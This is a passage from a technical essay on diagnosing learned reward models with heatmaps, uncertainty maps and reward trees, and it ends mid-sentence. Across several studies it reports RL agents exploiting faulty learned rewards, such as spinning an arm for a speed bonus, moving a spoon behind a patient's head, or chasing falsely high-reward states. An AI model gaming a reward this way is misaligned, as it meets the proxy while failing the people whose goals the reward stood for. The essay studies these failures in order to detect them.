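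Early termination can produce a dark region even where no rule applies. A vehicle driving at 20 m/s earns a reward of 0.67 per step, so it loses 6.7 if the episode ends ten steps early, which is more than the penalty for a violation. As in the example of the car and the brick wall, the network may assign this loss to the last few steps before the episode ends.

A sharp drop in the heatmap may come from episodes ending early. One way to check is to mark where recorded episodes ended and see whether those points line up with the edge of the drop. If they do, the early ending can be switched off in a simulator and the reward model retrained on new feedback. If the drop remains, it has some other cause. Some tasks don't have this problem. In the benchmark, the Half-Cheetah robot always runs for 1,000 steps, whereas the Walker robot's episode ends when it loses its balance. A dark region around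 unstable postures could therefore come from early endings for Walker but not for Half-Cheetah.

### Inferring a constraint from what experts gave up

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu use the idea that experts stop where they could have earned more reward. They assume that the reward is known and that the demonstrations are optimal. They first train a network on the demonstrations alone to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then combine two sources of evidence.

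One source is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Leaving aside the dynamics, they require

$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0$$

where a state is allowed if $c \le 0$. If an expert holds a steady speed although the reward still rises with speed, then $\nabla r$ isn't zero. The expert must be at the limit, and the cost must rise with speed as well.

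The other source is imagined alternatives, which the method generates by starting from a state in a demonstration, randomly changing the expert's next 24 actions and predicting where they would lead. If an alternative has a higher reward than the expert's actions, the expert presumably had a reason to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an alternative must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. The predictions are approximate in practice, but in each of five robot tasks, at least 92% of the selected alternatives contained a real violation.

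Training raises the average cost along each selected alternative, including any steps that were still safe, so some allowed states near the edge of a map may appear darker. For a robot called BlockedHopper, about a quarter of the states in the selected alternatives were safe.

#### Maps of four mazes

Zhang and colleagues plotted the learned cost for four mazes over a 161 by 161 grid of positions, with the agent's velocity set to zero. They marked the 15% of cells with the highest cost as unsafe, then divided the area these cells shared with the true unsafe region by the combined area of the two, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method that works from recorded data, and 0.38 for a modified imitation method. Their method scored highest on a round obstacle (0.82) and lowest on a maze called Obstacle (0.59).

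These heatmaps are slices at one velocity. The true unsafe regions depend only on position, but the network wasn't given this information and might have learned different regions for a moving agent. Under the 15% rule, even a network that ranked every cell correctly could score no more than 0.67 if the true region filled 10% of the maze. The comparison therefore shows which method ranks cells best, but not which one locates the boundary correctly.

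#### A good picture with a useless threshold

This difference was large in the robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the network only on the imagined alternatives. It assigned a higher cost to a violating state than to a safe one 78% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the full method. But it gave every recorded state a cost above zero, so it classified all of them as forbidden, and agents trained with it earned very little reward.

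By contrast, a version that used only the optimality conditions usually allowed too many states, and in four of the five tasks its ranking was close to chance or worse. Its only evidence was the experts' own states, which are all safe. Only the combined version both ranked states fairly well and allowed about the right share of them.

Rescaling the colours of the first version's cost map to run from its lowest cost to its highest could make it look better than the full method's map. A cost map should therefore include a line at the threshold between allowed and forbidden states.

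#### Measuring the offset directly

When the form of a constraint is known and only a number in it is unknown, the optimality conditions can be enough to find that number. Zhang and colleagues did this with one demonstration per task.

| Task | Unknown number | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| Quadcopter | Squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 |
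| Half-Cheetah | Lowest allowed position | −3 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt | Lowest allowed position | −3 | −2.05 |

The swimmer's obstacle has a true radius of 0.2, and the recovered radius is 0.22. The constraint recovered for BlockedAnt is much less accurate and would forbid almost a third of the allowed distance behind the origin. The BlockedAnt demonstration also fit the optimality conditions less well, so a poor fit can be a sign of an inaccurate constraint.

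#### Why the slope of the reward matters

The conditions contain $\nabla r$, so they depend on how the reward changes across states, not on its level. Zhang and colleagues tested replacing the known reward with a neural network. One network learned to match only the reward's values, and another learned to match its gradients too. They inferred a constraint with each network and counted violations in episodes of 1,000 steps.

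| Task | Values only | Values and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| BlockedAnt | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| BlockedHopper | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker_ls | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the true reward, Half-Cheetah had 54.3 violations, so matching gradients removed essentially all of the damage in that task. But the results vary a lot between runs, and in three of the tasks the agents also earned less. The fix also requires the true reward's gradients during training, which are not available when the reward comes from human feedback. Still, the experiment shows that two reward maps with nearly the same colours can lead to very different constraints if their slopes differ.

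### Safety learned from preferences

In an ordinary comparison, a person who rejects a clip because the car crashed gives the same answer as one who rejects it for being slightly too slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask people for their reasons. Their tasks are car-racing games in which the unsafe events are driving onto grass, hitting potholes and colliding with other cars.

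A user plays the game for a few minutes in a simulator learned from old recordings. The user can drive off the track there without harm, so the training data include the forbidden area beyond its edge. The user then compares pairs of clips from these drives. In one suggested weighting, the label is 1 if the user rejects a clip as unsafe and 0.75 if the user rejects it for an ordinary reason.

The loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ between the total rewards of the two clips. For a label of 1, which perfectly consistent answers produce, a larger difference always lowers the loss. Training therefore tends to put the deepest drop at the edge of the track. Its depth depends on the chosen weights and on when training stops, so it doesn't measure how much the user dislikes crashes.

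In experiments with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that stated reasons can significantly improve safety, though they sometimes worsen performance or another aspect of safety.

Comparisons often come from many people with different goals. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) assumes that each user has a personal reward but that all share a penalty $K$ for unsafe steps. Let $R$ be the largest absolute value of any personal reward for one step, and $L$ the number of steps in a trajectory. A safe trajectory then totals at least $-LR$, and an unsafe one at most $LR - K$. If $K > 2LR$, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will also score every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

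The vehicle's penalty of 5 is far too small to rank safe drives above unsafe ones. A 50-step drive at 30 m/s with one violation totals 45, while a safe drive at 15 m/s totals 25. Someone with these values would choose the unsafe drive, and their comparisons would teach the model that some violations are worth the extra speed. A large enough penalty guarantees that the totals are in the right order, but the theorem doesn't establish which steps will be dark on a map.

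Lin and Brown also show that a large enough group of users can determine the whole ranking. For ten trajectories, the required share of the data is between 50% and 90%, depending on how far apart the disputed trajectories are in that group's ranking. They tested an unbalanced dataset in which the majority, who wanted an agent to stay at a speed of 0, supplied ten times as much data as those who preferred 5. The learned reward was higher for safe than for unsafe behaviour, but it was also higher for the majority's preference.

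A higher speed could look forbidden on a heatmap when it was only unpopular. If the records identify the users, one can train a separate model for each. An edge that appears on every user's heatmap is more likely to reflect a safety rule than one that appears only on the majority's.

### Constraints that are not in the reward

To avoid the majority's influence on a new task, Lin and Brown learn a set of skills from the preferences. They then train a policy to choose among these skills using only the new task's reward, without adding the learned reward to it. The safety rules are part of the skills, so a heatmap of the reward that trains this policy doesn't show them.

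PAINT, a system for dosing insulin in type 1 diabetes, also places its constraint on the policy. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, let a patient draw a curve under past glucose records, from −1 for times when the dosing went against the patient's goal to +1 for times when it matched. A network learns to predict these values. Safety comes from a second policy, trained beforehand to keep glucose in a healthy range. The final policy chooses the dose $a$ that maximises

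$$\lambda\, Q(s,a) - \left(a - a_{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

where $Q$ is the expected return under the patient's reward and $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the dose that the safe policy would give.

If $Q$ rises by $q$ for each extra unit of insulin, the best dose is $a_{\text{safe}} + \lambda q/2$. The patient sets $\lambda$ with a slider, and doubling it doubles how far the best dose is from the safe dose. A high enough $\lambda$ would therefore override this constraint too.

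Suppose a patient mistakenly draws a high reward for large doses at low glucose. A heatmap of the reward over glucose and dose would be bright at that dangerous combination, even though with a small $\lambda$ the system would hardly act on it. If the patient drew sensible values instead, the heatmap would look reassuring, but it still wouldn't show how strongly the safe policy restrains the system.

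Emerson and colleagues report 15% lower risk than a commercial type of controller across common glucose goals. The patients and their drawings were simulated, and the 15% reduction is for the reward model and the safe policy combined, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A second heatmap over glucose and recent insulin, coloured by the difference between the final dose and the safe dose, could show where the constraint is active.

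## What a heatmap misses when other inputs are fixed

A reward model with 12 inputs has 66 possible pairs of axes. If each of the other ten inputs can be fixed at a low, middle or high value, every pair has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sets of reference values, or about 3.9 million slice heatmaps in total. Viewing them all at one per second would take 45 days without a break. A printed heatmap shows only one of these, and its author usually chose it for some reason other than finding faults.

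### Interactions with inputs that are not on the axes

A slice is misleading if an input that isn't on the axes changes the shape of the map. The invented vehicle's braking curve moves when the road is wet, but the dry map doesn't show this. The dry and wet maps differ by the full penalty of 5 over about 15% of their area.

The check that needs the fewest maps starts from one set of reference values and changes one input at a time. With three levels per input, this takes 20 extra maps per pair, or 1,386 maps for all 66 pairs, including the reference maps. It can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Suppose that in another reward model, the braking curve moves only if the road is wet and the anti-lock braking system is broken. If the reference values are a dry road and a working anti-lock system, changing either one alone has no effect.

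Slices through recorded states include the combinations that really occur. If 3% of the records have a wet road and a broken system, a random sample of 100 records contains at least one of them with a probability of 95%. For a combination that occurs once in a thousand records, the probability is only about 10%, so it is better to search. Let $h_c$ be the map with reference values $c$, and $c_0$ the values used in the original map. One can measure how much the shape changes by

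$$D(c) = \text{mean over cells of } \left|\left(h_c - \bar h_c\right) - \left(h_{c_0} - \bar h_{c_0}\right)\right|$$

where $\bar h_c$ is the average of the whole map. Subtracting the averages means that an input that only brightens or darkens everything doesn't count. For the vehicle's dry and wet maps, $D$ is about 1.2. Computing it for 1,000 recorded states on a coarse 20 by 20 grid takes 400,000 predictions, after which one can draw full maps for the few states with the highest values. An optimiser could also search outside the records, but it would probably end up at impossible combinations of correlated inputs.

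*Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (2021) presents software for a similar search. The software shows a series of slices, selected either because many observations lie nearby or because the model's predictions there have interesting properties. Its creators consider it useful for up to 30 inputs.

A search like this shows that the map changes but not which input is responsible. *REPID* (2022) makes the same point about individual curves. It splits the records by the values of another input so that the curves within each group have similar shapes, then averages each group separately. For the vehicle, splitting by road condition recovers the separate dry and wet maps. VINE instead groups similar curves first, then looks for an input that explains the groups. In one example in *REPID*, some of VINE's five groups still contained curves of different shapes.

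*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* extends the splitting to effect plots that handle correlated inputs better. The software package *Effector* (2024) automates much of this by scoring how much variation each average curve hides and selecting the inputs worth splitting. It draws one curve per input, so users would have to apply the splits to heatmaps separately.

Three levels per input may also be too few to find where a change happens. In one simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the sign of one input's effect depends on a second input, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the fitted model, nearly all of the change happens between −0.025 and 0.025. Maps at −0.8 and 0.8 would show that the effect reverses, but finding where would require many more maps, or a plot of how much the curves' slopes vary.

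### An input nobody thought to vary

When a reward model's inputs are images, the reward may depend on a fact that nobody has listed as an input. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model for a small game in which an agent moves around an 11 by 11 greyscale image towards a goal block. At the start of each episode, the goal appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the images before and after each move, and its predictions closely matched the true reward in this game.

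Computing the true reward requires the earlier image, because the agent hides the goal when it arrives. But a saliency map showed that the model responded mainly to the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a different rule that gives 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. Both rules give the same reward in ordinary play, where the goal disappears only when the agent stands on it. They tested their guess with handmade images.

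| Image after the move | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Negative |

A heatmap over the agent's row and column would not have revealed this fault. Whether the goal was in the top left or the bottom right, the map would have one bright cell, at the goal, and would look correct. The fault is visible only when the number of goals varies.

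The fault was harmless in one new setting. In a version of the game with goals in both corners, the model predicted about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on these predictions earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still hid one block, which raised the prediction. But Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to the object and earn no true reward.

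The researchers found a similar shortcut in Atari games by blurring one patch of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against bricks, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most. Seaquest updates the score as soon as the player earns a point, so the model could predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels. Breakout updates its score one step later, too late to help with the prediction. When the researchers removed the score display, the predictions for Seaquest became much noisier, while those for Breakout stayed the same.

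They then trained agents with and without the display and measured the true return. The learned reward always came from a model trained with the display.

| Game | Display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 |

Removing the display from Seaquest reduced return by 24% for the agent with the learned reward and by 47% for the agent with the true reward. The table therefore provides no evidence that the noisier predictions did much damage, although it has no error bars and the differences may be partly due to chance. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods can show when predictions change but not whether the change affects a policy. They also warn that a clean result could create a false sense of security.

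#### Causal confusion

Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the reward in the training data without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens during reward learning. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied it in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 simulated comparisons, then used the model to train an agent.

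| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful agent's behaviour than for the successful agent's, so the failure was in the reward model, not in the algorithm that trained the agent. High validation accuracy did not prevent bad behaviour. In another experiment, models with an accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

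In the reaching task, a robot arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. Speed happened to be weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent trained on this model folded its arm and spun much faster than anything in the training data. A heatmap over the fingertip's horizontal and vertical distance from the target, with both joint speeds held at zero, would not show this bonus. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, the agent did much better.

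The reward's slope with respect to speed was small, but speed varied over a huge range while the agent was spinning. Multiplying each input's slope by the range that input covers in a trained agent's behaviour therefore helps in choosing the axes. A slope of 0.01 over a range of 200 changes the reward by 2, more than a slope of 0.5 over a range of 1.

In the feeding task, the fault involved a relevant input, so removing irrelevant inputs did not help. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth in any direction. Because the spoon nearly always approached from the front in the training data, the model learned that moving it backwards was good, and the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A heatmap of spoon positions that ended at the face would look correct, but one that extended behind the head would show the reward continuing to rise.

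Newer methods still have the problem. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer clips in which a simulated robot handles the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A standard model chose the right clip 98% of the time with these colours, but only 54% after the colours were swapped. With images as input, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually preferred the red cube. A heatmap of gripper positions with the training colours would correctly show high reward around the large cube. A second heatmap with the colours swapped would reveal the mistake.

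Hwang and colleagues reduce the confusion by adding a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward model turns each clip into a vector $\phi$. They then split $\phi$ into the part that points in the direction of the reason and the rest:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

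Training requires $\phi_{\parallel}$ to explain the choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the reward from $\phi_{\perp}$ to be equal for both clips. After training on picking together with a placing task in which the larger cube was blue, the model's accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 82% with reasons, 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, and 60% without reasons. However, the reasons were generated automatically and were always correct, while people's reasons may not be.

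Reward models for language models have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists a response's length and style among the features that can raise its predicted reward without making it better.

### Cells without training data

A heatmap has a colour in every cell, including those where the model had no training examples. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show how harmful such cells can be. They used a 20 by 20 grid divided into an inner and an outer room, with a two-cell gap in the wall between them. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The reward model's only input is the agent's position, so a map of the grid shows the whole function, with no other inputs to hold at reference values.

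They trained a reward model and an agent together, as is usual, with simulated comparisons of the agent's behaviour. The agent mostly stayed in the inner room, so the model got little data about the outer one. Then they froze the reward model and trained fresh agents on it. Some did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The reward model had sometimes predicted very high rewards for cells in the outer room, and the fresh agents went there.

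More training of the original agent can make this worse. With the Half-Cheetah robot, McKinney and colleagues held the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. As the original agents improved with more training, the fresh agents did worse. A well-trained agent probably produces clips of good running and few of the clumsy movements that a fresh agent makes, so the reward model can't guide a fresh agent. The effect did not appear in a simpler grid, and McKinney and colleagues caution that all their tasks had simple rewards.

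An agent trained on a faulty reward tends to seek out states with little training data, because the predicted reward can be far too high there. Tien and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising the agent for leaving the training distribution, but the agent performed even worse. They also compared two reward models for a feeding task, one trained on noisy answers and the other on perfect answers. The model trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training states, but further from it on the states the agents visited. A heatmap can therefore look right where there is training data and still be wrong for the states the agent will reach.

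#### Masking cells by data density

The simplest remedy is to grey out cells that are far from the training data:

1. Divide every input by its standard deviation in the training data, so that metres and metres per second become comparable.
2. For each cell, take the full input, including the reference values, and find the distance to its tenth-nearest training state.
3. Compute the same distance for each training state. Use a high percentile, such as the 95th, as a cutoff.
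4. Grey out every cell whose distance is above the cutoff.

The distance to the training data has to include the reference values of the fixed inputs. Suppose the vehicle's training data has thousands of records at 30 m/s, all from dry roads. A mask based only on the plotted speed and distance would leave the 30 m/s column of the wet-road map uncovered, although the training data has no wet-road records at that speed.

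Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and inputs that don't affect the reward can make a state look further from the data than it is on the inputs that do. Plotting the training states over the map avoids the cutoff. *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* does this for the observations near each slice, with a colour gradient showing how near they are.

#### Ensembles

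Another remedy is to train several reward models from different starting weights and resampled data, then plot how much they disagree in each cell. With $K$ models whose average prediction is $\bar r$, the disagreement is the standard deviation

$$u(x_1, x_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat r_k(x_1, x_2, c) - \bar r(x_1, x_2, c)\right)^2}$$

Comparisons may not determine a reward's additive constant and scale, so the models' predictions should first be normalised over the same set of states. Suppose five models then predict 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 in one cell, and −4, −1, 0, 2 and 6.5 in another. Both cells average 0.7, so they have the same colour on a heatmap of the average, but their standard deviations are 0.06 and 3.5.

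Averaging an ensemble can also improve the reward itself. When McKinney and colleagues used the average of five networks in the two-room grid, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. Different networks tend to have false peaks in different places, so averaging lowers them. If one network predicts 15 for an outer cell and the other four predict 0, the average is 3, below a reward of 10 in the inner room.

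Agreement among the models can still be misleading. If the larger cube is always red, all five may learn to prefer red, and the map would show little disagreement.

#### Mean and variance from one model

*MAVRL* gets an uncertainty map from a single network. For each state and action, the network predicts a normal distribution of rewards, with a mean $\mu(s,a)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(s,a)$. The maps of its 10 by 10 grid come in pairs, one for the mean and one for the variance, and the pattern depends on the kind of feedback:

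- Demonstrations give low variance along the expert's path and leave much of the grid undetermined.
- Comparisons cover more of the grid, but can give a high reward to cells that agents often pass through on the way to something better.
- Ratings identify the goal reliably but contain little information about the cells around it.
- Stops, where a supervisor interrupts the agent, are informative about cells to avoid but not about where to go.

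With the kinds of feedback combined, the map looks much like the true reward. But in a test on the same type of grid, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.52 with all four kinds and between 0.62 and 0.72 with any one of them. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.46. Agents trained on the reward learned from all four kinds still achieved 95% of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

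The variance can be wrong too. The same network outputs both the mean and the variance, and training evaluates the variance only at states that appear in the feedback, so the network extrapolates it everywhere else. The variance also depends on assumptions about the people giving feedback. When simulated demonstrators made more mistakes than the model assumed, the agent's score on another grid fell from 80 to 15 with demonstrations alone and from 100 to 38 with all four kinds of feedback. A model that underestimates how often demonstrators make mistakes will probably also produce variances that are too low. All the feedback in these experiments was simulated.

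### Variables the model never receives

People may base their judgements on something that isn't one of the model's inputs. No choice of axes or reference values can reveal this, because a heatmap can only show how the reward changes with the model's inputs.

Tien and colleagues tested such a case by hiding the food from the reward model in the feeding task. The success rate of the agent trained on the learned reward fell from 97% to 4%, because the agent brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either, so the missing information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task. Without it, the reward model gave too much weight to the spoon's position and to some irrelevant joint movements. A heatmap of spoon positions would still be brightest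 somewhere near the mouth, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The same thing can happen when a reward is learned from demonstrations. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is better and that doctors make a mistake 25% of the time. Under the usual formula for a demonstrator's choices, a 75% share for B corresponds to an advantage of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If blood pressure is unrelated to the recorded variables, a heatmap over any two of them would show B ahead by 1.1 everywhere, although A is the right treatment for a quarter of patients.

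Their method assumes that the experts acted almost optimally and asks how much missing information would be needed to make that true. It first fits an ordinary reward $\bar r$ to the recorded data. Then it freezes $\bar r$ and gives each trajectory $n$ its own correction:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x, \mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

The function $\kappa$ is a bump centred on $\mu_k$, so each coefficient $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ in one part of the state space. A penalty keeps the coefficients small. The average sum of their absolute values estimates how much information is missing.

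In the simplest test, an agent walks to a central area and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden variable. Benac and colleagues plot the ordinary reward for each action as a heatmap over position. Below these heatmaps, they plot the average correction for left-turning and right-turning trajectories. The corrections are concentrated around where the paths divide. A map of the corrections shows where the recorded variables are not enough to explain the behaviour, which a map of the reward alone can't do.

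The next table shows how often the most likely action under each reward matched the expert's. For the navigation tasks, it counts only the areas where paths divide.

| Task and recorded variables | Ordinary reward | With corrections | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden variable behind two choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
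| Navigation, two independent hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, one weak predictor hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care, only time recorded | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

The higher accuracy is expected, because each trajectory's coefficients are fitted to the same actions used to measure it. In the intensive-care data, with 30 bumps and four possible treatments, each patient has 120 coefficients. The sizes of the coefficients are better evidence. They are about the same for the two tasks with one hidden variable and more than twice as large for the task with two. In the intensive-care data, adding weakly predictive variables to the time-only records left the size almost unchanged, at 13.6, while adding all the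 recorded variables more than halved it.

The remaining 5.6 could reflect something doctors saw at the bedside that the records lack, or it could reflect mistakes or disagreements about treatment. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes near-optimal decisions. Benac and colleagues add that the bumps may be hard to fit when there are many variables.

A rough version of this check, which needs no new model, is to look for recorded states that are nearly identical in every input but led to different actions or opposite preferences. If the differences are scattered at random within each patient's record or each annotator's answers, they are probably mistakes. If one patient consistently gets action A and another consistently gets action B, a hidden variable is more likely, and the people who made the decisions may be able to name it. The remedy is then to record that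 variable and retrain the reward model with it.

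## Checking a heatmap against other ways of inspecting a reward model

A dark band around an obstacle could mean that the reward model has learned to penalize collisions, which is what a viewer will probably conclude. It could also come from missing data, episodes that ended early or an input that isn't on the axes. Other methods can help distinguish these explanations, but the viewer first has to state the conclusion precisely enough that a test could show it to be wrong.

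### Turning an impression into a claim that can fail

Saliency maps encourage the same kind of guesswork. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents based on these maps. Of these claims, 40 explained what the agent had learned, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this.

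Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims based on saliency maps in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. One then tests the claim by changing the game in a way that should have a definite result if the claim is true. In Breakout, saliency maps are often bright around a "tunnel", a gap the ball has made in the bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay about as bright when it moves sideways. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the tunnel was dimmer in positions on the left and brighter in positions on the right, so its brightness depended heavily on location.

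They also tested Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which enemies seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, the enemy with the statistically clearest result of the five showed a correlation of −0.28 between distance and brightness, which fits that impression. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was only −0.03. Someone who had only the recording might have continued to believe that an enemy's distance from the player affected its brightness.

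The score display in Amidar was bright too. Resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random numbers made the agent earn much less reward, usually because it died early, yet the brightness of the display hardly changed. An agent's behaviour can therefore change a lot while the picture stays nearly the same. These tests cover one training algorithm and two games, so they show that such explanations can fail but don't measure how often.

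A heatmap has an advantage over a saliency map because it shows the model's actual predictions. If the cell for 20 m/s and 20 m on a dry road reads −4.33, nobody needs an experiment to confirm it. What needs testing is any claim about the rule behind the predictions, or about what an agent will do. Suppose the invented vehicle's network also takes the time of day as an input, and someone has seen only the dry map for noon:

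| Claim | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| The drop follows the braking distance, including friction | Set the road to wet | At 20 m/s the drop moves from 29 m to 58 m |
| The time of day doesn't matter | Set the time to midnight | The drop moves by less than one cell |
| An agent trained on this reward will brake in time | Train one and start it 100 m away at 20 m/s | It breaks the braking rule in under 1% of runs |

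The viewer should write down the predicted numbers before making the change. Otherwise almost any shift in the right direction will seem to confirm the claim. For an edge, these numbers come from the contour test in the section on constraints.

The change should also affect only what the claim is about. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that unintentionally alters something else that matters. A simulator's "rain" setting, for example, might make the road slippery and also reduce visibility, so either could shift the drop. They also warn against edits such as blurring part of the screen, which produce images the game could never show. It is safer to change the state of the simulator and let it recompute every input, or at least to draw a complete image by hand, as Michaud and colleagues did for their goal-block game.

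### Reward trees

A reward tree has explicit rules, so a reader doesn't have to infer them from predictions, as with a neural network. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input with a threshold, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The results sort every state into one of a small number of groups, called leaves, and all states in a leaf get the same reward.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, showed how to learn such trees from preference comparisons. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, improved the method and applied it to simulated jets. Their version has four steps:

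1. Give each recorded flight a single score, chosen so that the Bradley–Terry formula fits the comparisons as well as possible.
2. Divide each flight's score equally among its time steps. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that fall into it.
3. Grow the tree. Starting from a single leaf, try every threshold on every input and keep the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. Repeat until no split helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
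4. Prune the tree by removing questions one at a time, then choose the size with the best balance between accuracy and a small penalty per leaf.

If flight $i$ has score $g_i$ and $T_i$ steps, of which $n_{i,l}$ fall into leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{i,l}\, g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_{i,l}}$$

For example, suppose two flights of 20 steps each score 40 and 10, or 2 and 0.5 per step. A leaf with six steps from the better flight and two from the worse one gets $(6 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5)/8 = 1.625$.

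The original method chose splits that grouped steps from flights with similar scores, which is faster but less directly related to the comparisons. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) had also tried choosing splits by the Bradley–Terry loss, but this took far more computation and was more prone to overfitting.

#### The aircraft study

The agent flew a jet in three tasks. In Follow, it had to turn around and fly in formation with another jet. In Chase, it had to keep an erratic jet in sight at a fixed distance without flying too low. In Land, it had to approach a runway. The reward models could use 30 candidate features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle. Simulated evaluators made 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, and in the main experiments they always preferred the flight with the higher true reward.

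The table shows how much true reward the resulting agents lost. A value of 0 means an agent did as well as one trained directly on the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random actions. Each value is the median of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
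| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The improved trees' agents flew worse than the networks' agents in every task, but not by much in Chase and Land. In Follow and Land, the trees still predicted the comparisons more accurately, so accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to behaviour, as in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues. With both kinds of model, performance didn't drop significantly until about 20% of the answers were wrong. No real pilots took part, and every feature in the true rewards was among the 30 candidates, so the study doesn't cover judgements based on something the model never receives.

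#### What the thresholds reveal

Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for Chase in detail. The true reward was

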